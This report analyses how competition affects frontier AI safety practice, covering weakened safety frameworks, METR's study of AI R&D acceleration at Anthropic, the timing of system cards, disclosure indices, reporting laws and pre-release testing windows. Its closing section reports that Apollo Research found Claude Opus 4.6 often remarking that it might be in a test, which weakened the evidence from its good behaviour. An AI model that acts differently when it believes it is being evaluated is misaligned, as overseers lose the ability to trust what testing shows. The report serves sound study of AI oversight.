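If the race models are right, we would expect companies to promise less on safety as competition increases, and to cite their rivals as the reason. Outsiders can rarely tell how many hours a company spends on testing, but they can see whether its promises have weakened by comparing versions of its public safety framework.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the clearest example. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. In a post quoted in Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026), Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards,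 "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* reports that the company will no longer stop developing a model it considers dangerous if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee's personal defence of the change, points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. That makes the revision less of a betrayal, but it supports the race model, because those commitments depended from the start on what rivals did.

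Anthropic also believes that a pause would give less careful companies more influence. In the 2013 model, a team has high enmity if it thinks a rival's success would be bad, and it then accepts more risk to win. A company that trusts itself more than its rivals can therefore race harder because it cares about safety. If several companies think this way, they can all be sincere and still end up with less safety than any of them wants.

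OpenAI made its promises partly conditional on rivals before Anthropic's revision. Its 2025 *Preparedness Framework* allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though this does not show that OpenAI has done so. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this could weaken standards collectively over time. If one company loosens a requirement because of a rival's release, its own next release could give the rival a reason to do the same. The standards were already vague. The paper scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries, and the median score was 18%.

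In a broader test, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven companies. It recorded whether each commitment stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document, and noted any new ones. It then checked whether the company's own account of the revision disclosed each material change, meaning one that affects what the commitment requires.

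Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened, removed or moved the commitment. Eight revisions came with an account of the changes. Those accounts did not make clear 252 of 392 material changes (64%), including new commitments. On a more lenient count, which accepts a vague mention of the kind of commitment affected, they missed 118 (30%). On the strict count, 70% of weakened commitments went unreported, compared with 52% of strengthened ones.

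| Revision | Material changes | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added | Not made clear in the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 58 |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 24 |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 13 |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 54 |

Some of the losses directly affect testing. OpenAI's earlier framework committed the company to "continue to enable external research and government access", while version 2 has only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation. OpenAI's twelve-item list of changes does not include this one.

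The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments. If those count as changes, weakenings make up slightly under half of the total. Zhu also counts a change that goes in both directions as a weakening, though the share is still 70% without those cases. Language models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently.

The reason developers have weakened their commitments is harder to establish than the trend itself. Early commitments may have been badly designed, and Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its policy partly as the result of more than two years' experience with it. California law may also discourage firm promises, since the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. But in the documented revisions made before the law took effect in January 2026, 78% of changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared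 with 72% in later revisions, so the law is unlikely to be the main explanation.

Competition explains Anthropic's revision, which the company attributed to it, better than it explains those of Google DeepMind and Meta. Those two companies faced the same rivals, but their revisions in the table strengthened more commitments than they weakened. A weaker written promise removes one obstacle to testing less when a launch date is close, but it does not prove that a company tests less.

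### Reputation, liability and the "race to the top"

Companies also have commercial reasons to test. A bank that uses a model to process documents will not stay with a supplier whose updates keep breaking its software, and a public failure can damage a company's reputation for years. As Askell and colleagues describe it, customers who can tell safe products from unsafe ones should pay more for the safe ones, and companies that expect to stay in business should protect their reputations.

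Pressure from customers works much better for some dangers than for others. A bank notices when a model makes mistakes in its accounts, but it cannot easily tell whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen, and most of the victims would be people who never bought anything from the developer. Companies therefore have good reason to test for reliability even when they are in a hurry, and the tests most at risk of being cut are those for rare harms to strangers.

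Liability is meant to deal with harm to third parties, but a company cannot pay out more than it has. Askell and colleagues note that this limit may lead a company to give too little weight to catastrophes. Courts also act after the damage is done. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that liability is vital but insufficient on its own.

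Amodei has a more ambitious answer to the race models, which he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he explains that one company shows a responsible practice is possible, and others copy it because they want the same employees and customers. He does not mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates tell them this.

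In the terms of Askell and colleagues, recruits and customers increase the benefit of being careful and reduce the benefit of skimping. Some evidence suggests that this happens. In another post on Anthropic's revised policy, Mowshowitz credits the original version with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks, an idea that later entered state law. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that when Amodei committed Anthropic in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

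Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Anthropic develops very powerful AI quickly to gain influence over other companies, which encourages them to copy its speed as well as its safeguards. He thinks this tradeoff is worthwhile only if the safeguards are adequate, and that Anthropic's are far from it. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, though it also gives a company more power to raise others' standards. He says the strategy still works, less powerfully, for a company that isn't ahead, which Mowshowitz takes as a reason for Anthropic not to insist on leading. Mowshowitz also suspects that some recruits praise a practice because they want to fit in, which would give rival companies a false idea of how much it matters.

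He objects to the February revision because people had relied on Anthropic's promises, and he argues that breaking them makes later coordination harder, both between companies and with governments. In the cooperation model, breaking promises lowers p, the probability each company assigns to its rivals being careful. A company that led others to adopt frameworks can therefore also lead them to expect that companies will weaken their frameworks under pressure.

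Amodei no longer relies on example alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he concluded that companies must slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risk can keep up, and he called for industry-wide coordination with government support. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since voluntarily delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. A theoretical model with two equally matched companies would not predict this, though a company with a comfortable lead can delay without falling behind. Rivals can copy the use of outside evaluators more easily than such a delay, because a company can let evaluators in without moving its launch date.

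## How fast models change and how soon safety reports follow

The best public models have improved at a fairly steady rate since 2024. At Anthropic, which let METR study its internal data for eleven weeks, progress appears to have roughly doubled in speed when unreleased models are included. Despite this speedup, safety reports have not fallen further behind. Companies published reports for several prominent 2025 models three to six weeks after release, or not at all, but later flagship models from the same companies had reports on launch day.

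### What public models show

A single benchmark, or standardised test, stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines many of them in its Capabilities Index, which uses 37 benchmarks according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

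expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch estimates all the capabilities and difficulties together from published results, so it can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as results from other models link the benchmarks.

Epoch finds that the best public score has risen by 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, a gain of 15 points a year would take a model from 50% to about 82% in one year and about 95% in two, leaving little room to measure further progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in METR's own tests of public models, whose abilities are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure.

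Todd notes that Epoch dates the current, faster trend to early 2024. People disagree about whether progress has sped up again since then. Writing before METR published its study of Anthropic, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's research from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change came from using AI to do the research. It published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

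METR's access included test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, spending on AI agents, staff surveys, and about 15 interviews, according to its own list, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic refused a small number of METR's requests for data.

METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch index. Since October 2025, scores on it have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had put the earlier trend at about 13.6 points a year in its account of Claude Opus 4.7. If that is the right baseline, the new rate is about 26 points a year (13.6 × 1.9).

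The confidence interval describes uncertainty about growth on one index, and METR's judgement about the underlying abilities is less precise. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", meaning tasks whose answers a program or another model can grade. METR's staff disagreed about the evidence, though most of those on the project accepted the estimate, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

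METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speed-up. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it but cannot explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest reading, if Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled, it would be 1.2 times the old rate without AI. METR adds that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

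Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people put little effort into them and individual gains do not add up to the same gain for a company.

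The arithmetic of bottlenecks shows how both figures could be true. Suppose AI makes a share f of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged. The whole project then moves at

overall speed = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/12)

When f is 55%, people could honestly report a twelvefold gain on just over half of the work while the company progressed only about twice as fast, because experiments still take time to run and people still have to decide what to try next.

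METR may have overestimated the acceleration for several reasons. Its index favours tasks that are easy to check, factors other than AI may have mattered more than METR thinks, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster by comparison. METR may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some growth rates have risen further recently and the index has sometimes understated how much a model's real-world impact grew. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study and it isn't confident in this conclusion.

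Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster.

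The concern is reasonable because publishing the methods could speed up the race that worries METR. But without them, the public has to rely on METR's judgement. METR takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic's interests are less clear. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a finding of very fast progress might please investors. The same finding might embarrass the company, because its chief executive had just called for a slowdown.

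### How unreleased models hide a speed-up

The studies of public models and METR's study of Anthropic can both be right, because public scores cover only the models that companies have chosen to release, and the time between finishing a model and releasing it can change.

Suppose a company always waits six months after finishing a model before releasing it. If its research doubles in speed in October, its public releases won't show the change until April. Outsiders will then need to see several more models to tell a faster trend from one unusually good release.

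If the wait also grows, the public record may never show the full change:

public growth = internal growth × (1 − increase in delay per month, in months)

For example, a company's internal models might gain 28 points a year, twice the old rate of 14. If the wait before release grows from one month to seven over the same year, an increase of half a month every month, the public models gain 28 × (1 − 0.5) = 14 points, the same as before.

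Anthropic's models show a similar pattern. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend, or about five months of progress at 13.6 points a year. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out later, was only about 1 point above the trend. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate.

METR also had access to results from unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the study, in July, August–September and September–October 2026. Anthropic had estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR's estimate rose to 1.9 with the newer unreleased models. The difference is small compared with the uncertainty in either figure, so the unreleased models strengthen the case for a speed-up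 but don't prove it on their own.

METR studied only Anthropic. Other companies may not have sped up as much, and a change at one company can have little effect on an index that tracks the best public model from any company.

### Counting releases and advances

The pace of releases depends on what counts as a release. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, GPT-5.1 on 12 November and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, at intervals of 97 and 29 days. But a new version may be much more capable than the last or differ mostly in tone.

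Counting only models that beat the previous record would leave out minor updates, but it would also leave out models such as Claude Opus 4.7, which needed safety testing even though it didn't advance Anthropic's frontier (Mythos Preview already scored higher). A count of all releases therefore reflects a safety team's workload better than a count of records, which is useful for describing competition between companies.

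Record benchmark scores can also come from measurement error. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates AI companies, benchmark makers, customers and regulators. In each round, every company gets a slightly random score on each benchmark, and its published score is the highest it has ever had. Published scores therefore never fall, and any result above the old maximum counts as an advance.

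This rule makes models appear to improve even when they haven't. If a model's true score stays at 50 and each measurement has a typical error of 1 point, the best of ten attempts will average about 51.5. On a real leaderboard with several companies close together, errors this large could also change which one ranks first.

Dave and colleagues mainly studied whether benchmark scores match what customers get. In their simulation, keeping benchmark questions private narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. They treat this result as a hypothesis about real markets, but it is still a reason to take seriously METR's worry that easily graded tests can exaggerate progress on work that is harder to define.

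### Release dates and report dates

The documentation lag is easier to measure than how fast capabilities improve because it requires only two dates, those of a model's first public access and its first system card or model card. The table covers the models in the best-known disputes of 2025 and some later flagship models from the same companies. Access counts as public here even if the company called it a preview or limited it to subscribers.

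| Model or product | First public access | Safety report | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | no system card | none published |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 days |
| xAI Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
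| OpenAI GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 days |
| xAI Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 days |
| Google Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 days |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 22 September 2026 | 0 days |

Google defended releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before its model card by calling the release "experimental". It said it had already tested the model and would publish a card when the model became generally available. That happened in June, so the card was early by Google's standard. But Google had opened the model to non-paying users four days after launch, and they faced the same risks whatever the release was called. The first card was only six pages long, and critics said it had too little detail for outsiders to tell whether Google was keeping its safety promises. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company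 of breaking commitments it had made at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Google said it was meeting them.

OpenAI said it didn't publish a system card for GPT-4.1 because it was "not a frontier model". This was partly fair, since two days later OpenAI released o3, a stronger model, with a system card. Critics replied that GPT-4.1 was much better at programming than the models it replaced, and that safety reports are meant to cover improvements like this. A month after launching GPT-4.1, OpenAI put some of the model's safety scores on a new web page, with much less explanation than a system card would give.

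For Grok 4, the dispute was over whether xAI had run the safety tests at all. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for launching the model without a safety report. They worked for xAI's rivals, but anyone could easily confirm that the report was missing. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI already had results it could have published, at least in summary, before the 42 days were up.

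Google's delay in publishing a safety report fell from 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro to none for Gemini 3 Pro, and xAI's fell from 42 days to none in a little over four months. Models did not improve more slowly in the second half of the period, so it is hard to argue that rapid progress makes late reports unavoidable. Both companies were evidently able to have a report ready on launch day when they chose to.

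The table is a selection that deliberately includes the disputed cases, so it cannot show how common late reports are. It also does not show how the companies closed the gap. They may have started writing earlier, delayed the launch, or published less thorough reports.

### What companies disclose

Three projects compare how much companies disclose.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies one point for each of 100 questions they answer adequately, on topics such as training data, computing power, testing and monitoring after release. In the December 2025 edition, 13 companies averaged 41 points, down from 58 in 2024. Meta fell from 60 to 31, and Mistral, a French developer, fell from 55 to 18. Some of the 17-point drop in the average comes from tougher questions and a different set of companies, so it is not a direct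 measure of how much disclosure changed. The results do suggest that disclosure had not kept up with what the researchers thought companies should report.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader and rates how well companies manage risk. For the December 2025 edition, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They used American school grades, which the institute converted to numbers, with an A worth 4 and a C worth 2.

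| Company | Transparency Index, out of 100 | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.67) |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 41 | C (2.08) |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ (2.31) |
| DeepSeek | 32 | D (1.02) |
| Meta | 31 | D (1.10) |
| Alibaba | 26 | D− (0.98) |
| xAI | 14 | D (1.17) |

IBM had by far the highest transparency score, at 95, but is not in the safety index. Among the companies in both indexes, the rankings are similar at the top but differ more further down. OpenAI scores lower than Google for transparency but higher for safety, while xAI is last for transparency and fourth for safety. The safety grades depend more on the panel's judgement, and the institute that chose the questions campaigns for stricter control of AI.

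xAI's score of 14 is especially useful beside the dates. The company published a card with Grok 4.1 on launch day, only weeks before the index came out. A zero in the delay column is thus compatible with very little disclosure overall, much of which concerns matters that a safety card does not normally cover.

The 2025 AI Agent Index covers products instead of companies. It examines 30 prominent AI agents, which are systems that can take a series of actions with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. The researchers recorded 45 kinds of information about each agent from public sources and correspondence with developers. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 agents and no information on third-party testing for 23. Only four agents had their own system card.

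Part of this gap may exist because a company that builds an agent on someone else's model expects the model's card to cover the risks. But a card for a model that answers questions contains little information about what happens when a different company connects it to email and a payment system. So the date of the model's card doesn't show whether anyone documented the agent in time.

### When the law requires a report

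Until 2026, companies could mostly decide when to publish safety reports. That changed on 1 January 2026, when California's Senate Bill 53 took effect. Besides requiring risk summaries from large developers, the law requires every frontier developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information.

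The law would make both Google's and OpenAI's 2025 explanations harder to use. It treats a model as deployed when the developer makes it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A small test with selected partners might qualify for this exception, but an app open to millions of people would be much less likely to, even if the company called it "experimental". The law also defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, so a company cannot avoid the duty simply by saying that another of its models is better. However, outsiders will often be unable to check whether a model crosses the threshold, because companies rarely publish their training compute.

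New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended in 2026, it closely follows California's law, and the report is also due by the time of deployment. However, it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California generally allows 15 days.

The European Union's Code of Practice requires its signatories to give the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the EU market. A company acting in good faith can take up to 15 more business days to deliver the full report if it sends an interim version first. That is normally 21 calendar days, almost the same as Google's delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Unlike users in 2025, the regulator would already have the interim report.

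| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | the public | before or at deployment |
| New York RAISE Act | the public, from 2027 | before or at deployment |
| EU Code of Practice | the EU's AI Office | by market release, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |

These rules overlap enough that METR has published a guide for laboratory staff, which also covers a measure in Illinois. They differ most in who can read the report. The European regulator may receive detailed results that the public never sees, because signatories need to publish only a summary, and only where it is necessary for dealing with the risks. California requires publication but lets companies redact trade secrets and information that could endanger public safety or security. Companies must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version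 for five years.

California's law cannot be the only reason for the shorter delays. Anthropic and OpenAI published the cards for Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 on the day of release, before the governor signed the law in September 2025. xAI and Google published the cards for Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro before it took effect, though they may have been preparing for it.

### Reports that are on time but incomplete

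Companies can meet every deadline and still publish a report that doesn't justify its conclusions. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that dealt with automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its own conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models. METR thought the survey had too few respondents and poorly designed questions, and that its results were of little use for judging the overall risk.

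The wording of a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy could matter for the company's next risk report, in August. The threshold is for when AI "dramatically" speeds up the company's research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development more closely, so whether the speedup is just under or just over two affects whether those measures should already be in place.

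The public version said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also said that the overall figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from numbers in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

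In its review of the report's section on automated R&D (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone who read only the public version would have known when Anthropic published its conclusion but not how close the decision was.

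By early November, Anthropic had said in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study and had not seen the unredacted report, thinks the company already has. They disagree partly about how to interpret a policy and partly about evidence that Anthropic has not made public.

Anthropic published the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on launch day, but the outside evaluation summarized in it covered only one kind of risk. In this preliminary evaluation, METR (2026) used five capability tasks and considered whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research. METR did not assess the model's alignment or try to verify that Anthropic had complied with its policy. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text.

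A late safety report doesn't show whether the testing was also late. Google and xAI both published model cards after release but said they had tested the models beforehand. To judge the testing, outsiders would need to know which checkpoint each team examined, how long it spent, which tests it dropped, and whether a bad result could still have delayed the launch.

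## How long outside testers get before release

Since September 2024, outside testers whose access dates are public have had between three working days and four weeks with a frontier model before its release, and most had about a week. OpenAI gave testers access to GPT-4 longer before release, but testing periods since then have lengthened and shortened without a clear trend. Nearly all are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's Code of Practice calls appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks, its term for large-scale harms from the most capable models.

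### The disclosed windows

A "week of access" can be counted in several ways. Calendar access runs from the day a tester receives the model until the tester loses access or the model is released to the public. Working days exclude weekends, although automated tests can run through them. Time on the final checkpoint counts only days with the released version. This last count matters most to users because an updated version might give different findings, as the American and British governments' AI safety institutes warned in their report on OpenAI's o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

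*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the most convenient collection of disclosed testing windows. It needs some caution because miclchen compiled it with an AI model, made only spot checks, and advises readers to consult the original documents. In the table below, only the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 come from a primary document, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). The other rows rely on miclchen's quotations, which have not been checked against the originals. The working days are the weekdays in each period, except for UK AISI's three days with Opus 4.6.

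| Model and release | Outside tester | Calendar time | Working days | Version tested, if stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | recruited experts | recruiting began about 7 months before launch | not stated | |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | recruited experts | about 2.5 months before launch | not stated | various snapshots |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | 5 | |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | earlier checkpoint |
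| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | 11 to 15 | |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks of access at most, 3 weeks of evaluation | 15 to 20 | first checkpoint arrived 4 weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | 5 | early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | 10 | |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | 6 | |
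| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | US CAISI | 1 week | 5 | |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | not stated | 3 | early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | US CAISI | 1 week | 5 | final version, unless the general rule in the card has an unstated exception |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days at most | 8 at most | early checkpoint and one later checkpoint |
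| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 | two pre-release checkpoints |

CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the successor to US AISI. SecureBio is a non-profit that works on biological risks.

OpenAI's system card for o3 lists 15 days for METR's testing, while METR wrote that it did the work in three weeks. The figures agree if OpenAI counted only working days, but OpenAI may have been describing a shorter period.

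The last column is the least informative. Several testers had only early versions, and only CAISI's week with Opus 4.6 may have been spent entirely on a final version. The system card says its evaluations refer to the final snapshot unless it specifies otherwise, and it doesn't specify a different snapshot for CAISI. UK AISI mainly tested an early snapshot of the same model but later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to hold for the final one.

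The table ends in April 2026. METR's list of its own evaluations continues with GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Claude Opus 5.5 in September, but it doesn't include how long each evaluation lasted. The table includes only cases in which someone disclosed a duration, so it may not represent the industry.

### Shorter, or just uneven?

The case for a long decline in testing time depends heavily on GPT-4. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and launched the model in March 2023, but those seven months cover the whole programme. An expert who joined in January would have had far less time, and the passage miclchen quotes doesn't specify how long anyone had the model. The figure of two and a half months for GPT-4o has the same problem. METR's six days with o1-preview are the time one organisation had with one model. Comparing the length of a whole programme with one organisation's access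 exaggerates the fall, though a seven-month programme still gave OpenAI much more time to act on what its testers found.

It is fairer to compare how long one tester had with one company's models. METR had 6 days with OpenAI's o1-preview, 7 with GPT-4.5, two to three weeks with o3, three weeks of evaluation for GPT-5 and two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its testing time improved through GPT-5, then shortened somewhat for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a more specialised model. UK AISI had 7 days with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, 8 with Opus 4.5 and three working days with Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 period was clearly the shortest, but three models are too few to establish a trend, and UK AISI may have chosen to run a narrower set of tests.

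Testing time also differs between testers of the same model. CAISI had a week with Opus 4.6, while UK AISI's misalignment tests took three working days, so a single figure for that model's testing time would be misleading.

### The 20-day standard

Appendix 3.4 of the Code, published in July 2025, says that "at least 20 business days is appropriate" for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations, says that at least 20 business days are often necessary for substantially novel systems.

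Among the recent models, GPT-5 comes closest to the standard. METR received its first checkpoint on 10 July 2025, exactly 20 weekdays before the release on 7 August. But METR spent three weeks on the evaluation and gave OpenAI preliminary results on 1 August, and it is unclear whether it kept access afterwards. GPT-5 therefore meets the standard only if the whole period from first checkpoint to release counts. The other testing windows since September 2024 run from 3 to 15 working days.

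A window shorter than 20 business days does not automatically breach the Code, which calls that length "appropriate" and allows for exceptions by saying "most". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) says at one point that the Code "requires" 20 business days, which is stronger than the Code's wording. A minor update may not need four weeks of testing, but it is harder to justify only one week for a new flagship model.

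Longer windows have a drawback besides delay. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a checkpoint handed over four weeks before launch may differ too much from the released model. Unless the developer freezes the model, testers still need some days at the end to repeat the important tests.

### What testers told the press

On 11 April 2025, five days before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that staff and outside groups had recently had just days to evaluate new models, and that the testing had become less thorough. GPT-4 had undergone six months of testing. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes a current tester: "This is when we should be more cautious, not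 less".

The complaint about the type of testing was at least as serious as the one about time. OpenAI had committed to using custom datasets, further training and outside experts to test whether its models could be misused, for example to make biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, the Financial Times found that OpenAI had done this only with older, less capable models. A former technical employee also called it bad practice to test checkpoints that the company would later change.

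OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the released models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that testers had only days to test, since a test that once took a month of manual work may now take an afternoon. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about misuse testing, because faster automated tests do not replace a slow test that the company has stopped doing.

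Many outlets repeated the story, but they all relied on the same eight people, most of them anonymous. They may have included those most unhappy with the change. METR had at least 15 days to test o3, so not every tester of that model had only "days" if the word means less than a week. That description fits METR's earlier windows for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 quite well. Most likely, testers had very different amounts of time, and some of those with the least spoke to a reporter.

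Fifteen months later, some testers made similar complaints about the industry as a whole. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, they said they were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios doesn't say how many testers said this or which models they meant, and the disclosed windows end in April, so readers can't check the claim against the table.

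The more specific complaint in the Axios article is about how much testing fits into the time available. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the developer limits how many requests it accepts. Suppose a tester wants to run 200 tasks five times each, and each run takes 60 requests, for a total of 60,000. At a limit of 1,000 requests an hour, the work takes 60 hours, or two and a half days. If four testers share that limit equally, it takes ten days, which is longer than a seven-day testing window.

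Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that the short windows and limited access arose because companies grant access voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them. This may also affect the evidence, because a tester who wants access to the next model has a reason not to complain publicly about the last one.

### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, which means covertly working against the developer to pursue a goal the model was not meant to have. Anthropic gave Apollo an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January. It released the model publicly on 5 February, 12 days after Apollo received the first checkpoint.

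In preliminary tests, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model's output very often included remarks that it might be in a test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of how it would act in real use. Apollo decided that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time to develop, so it declined to give a formal assessment. In a co-written summary in Anthropic's system card, Apollo says that its testing should not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

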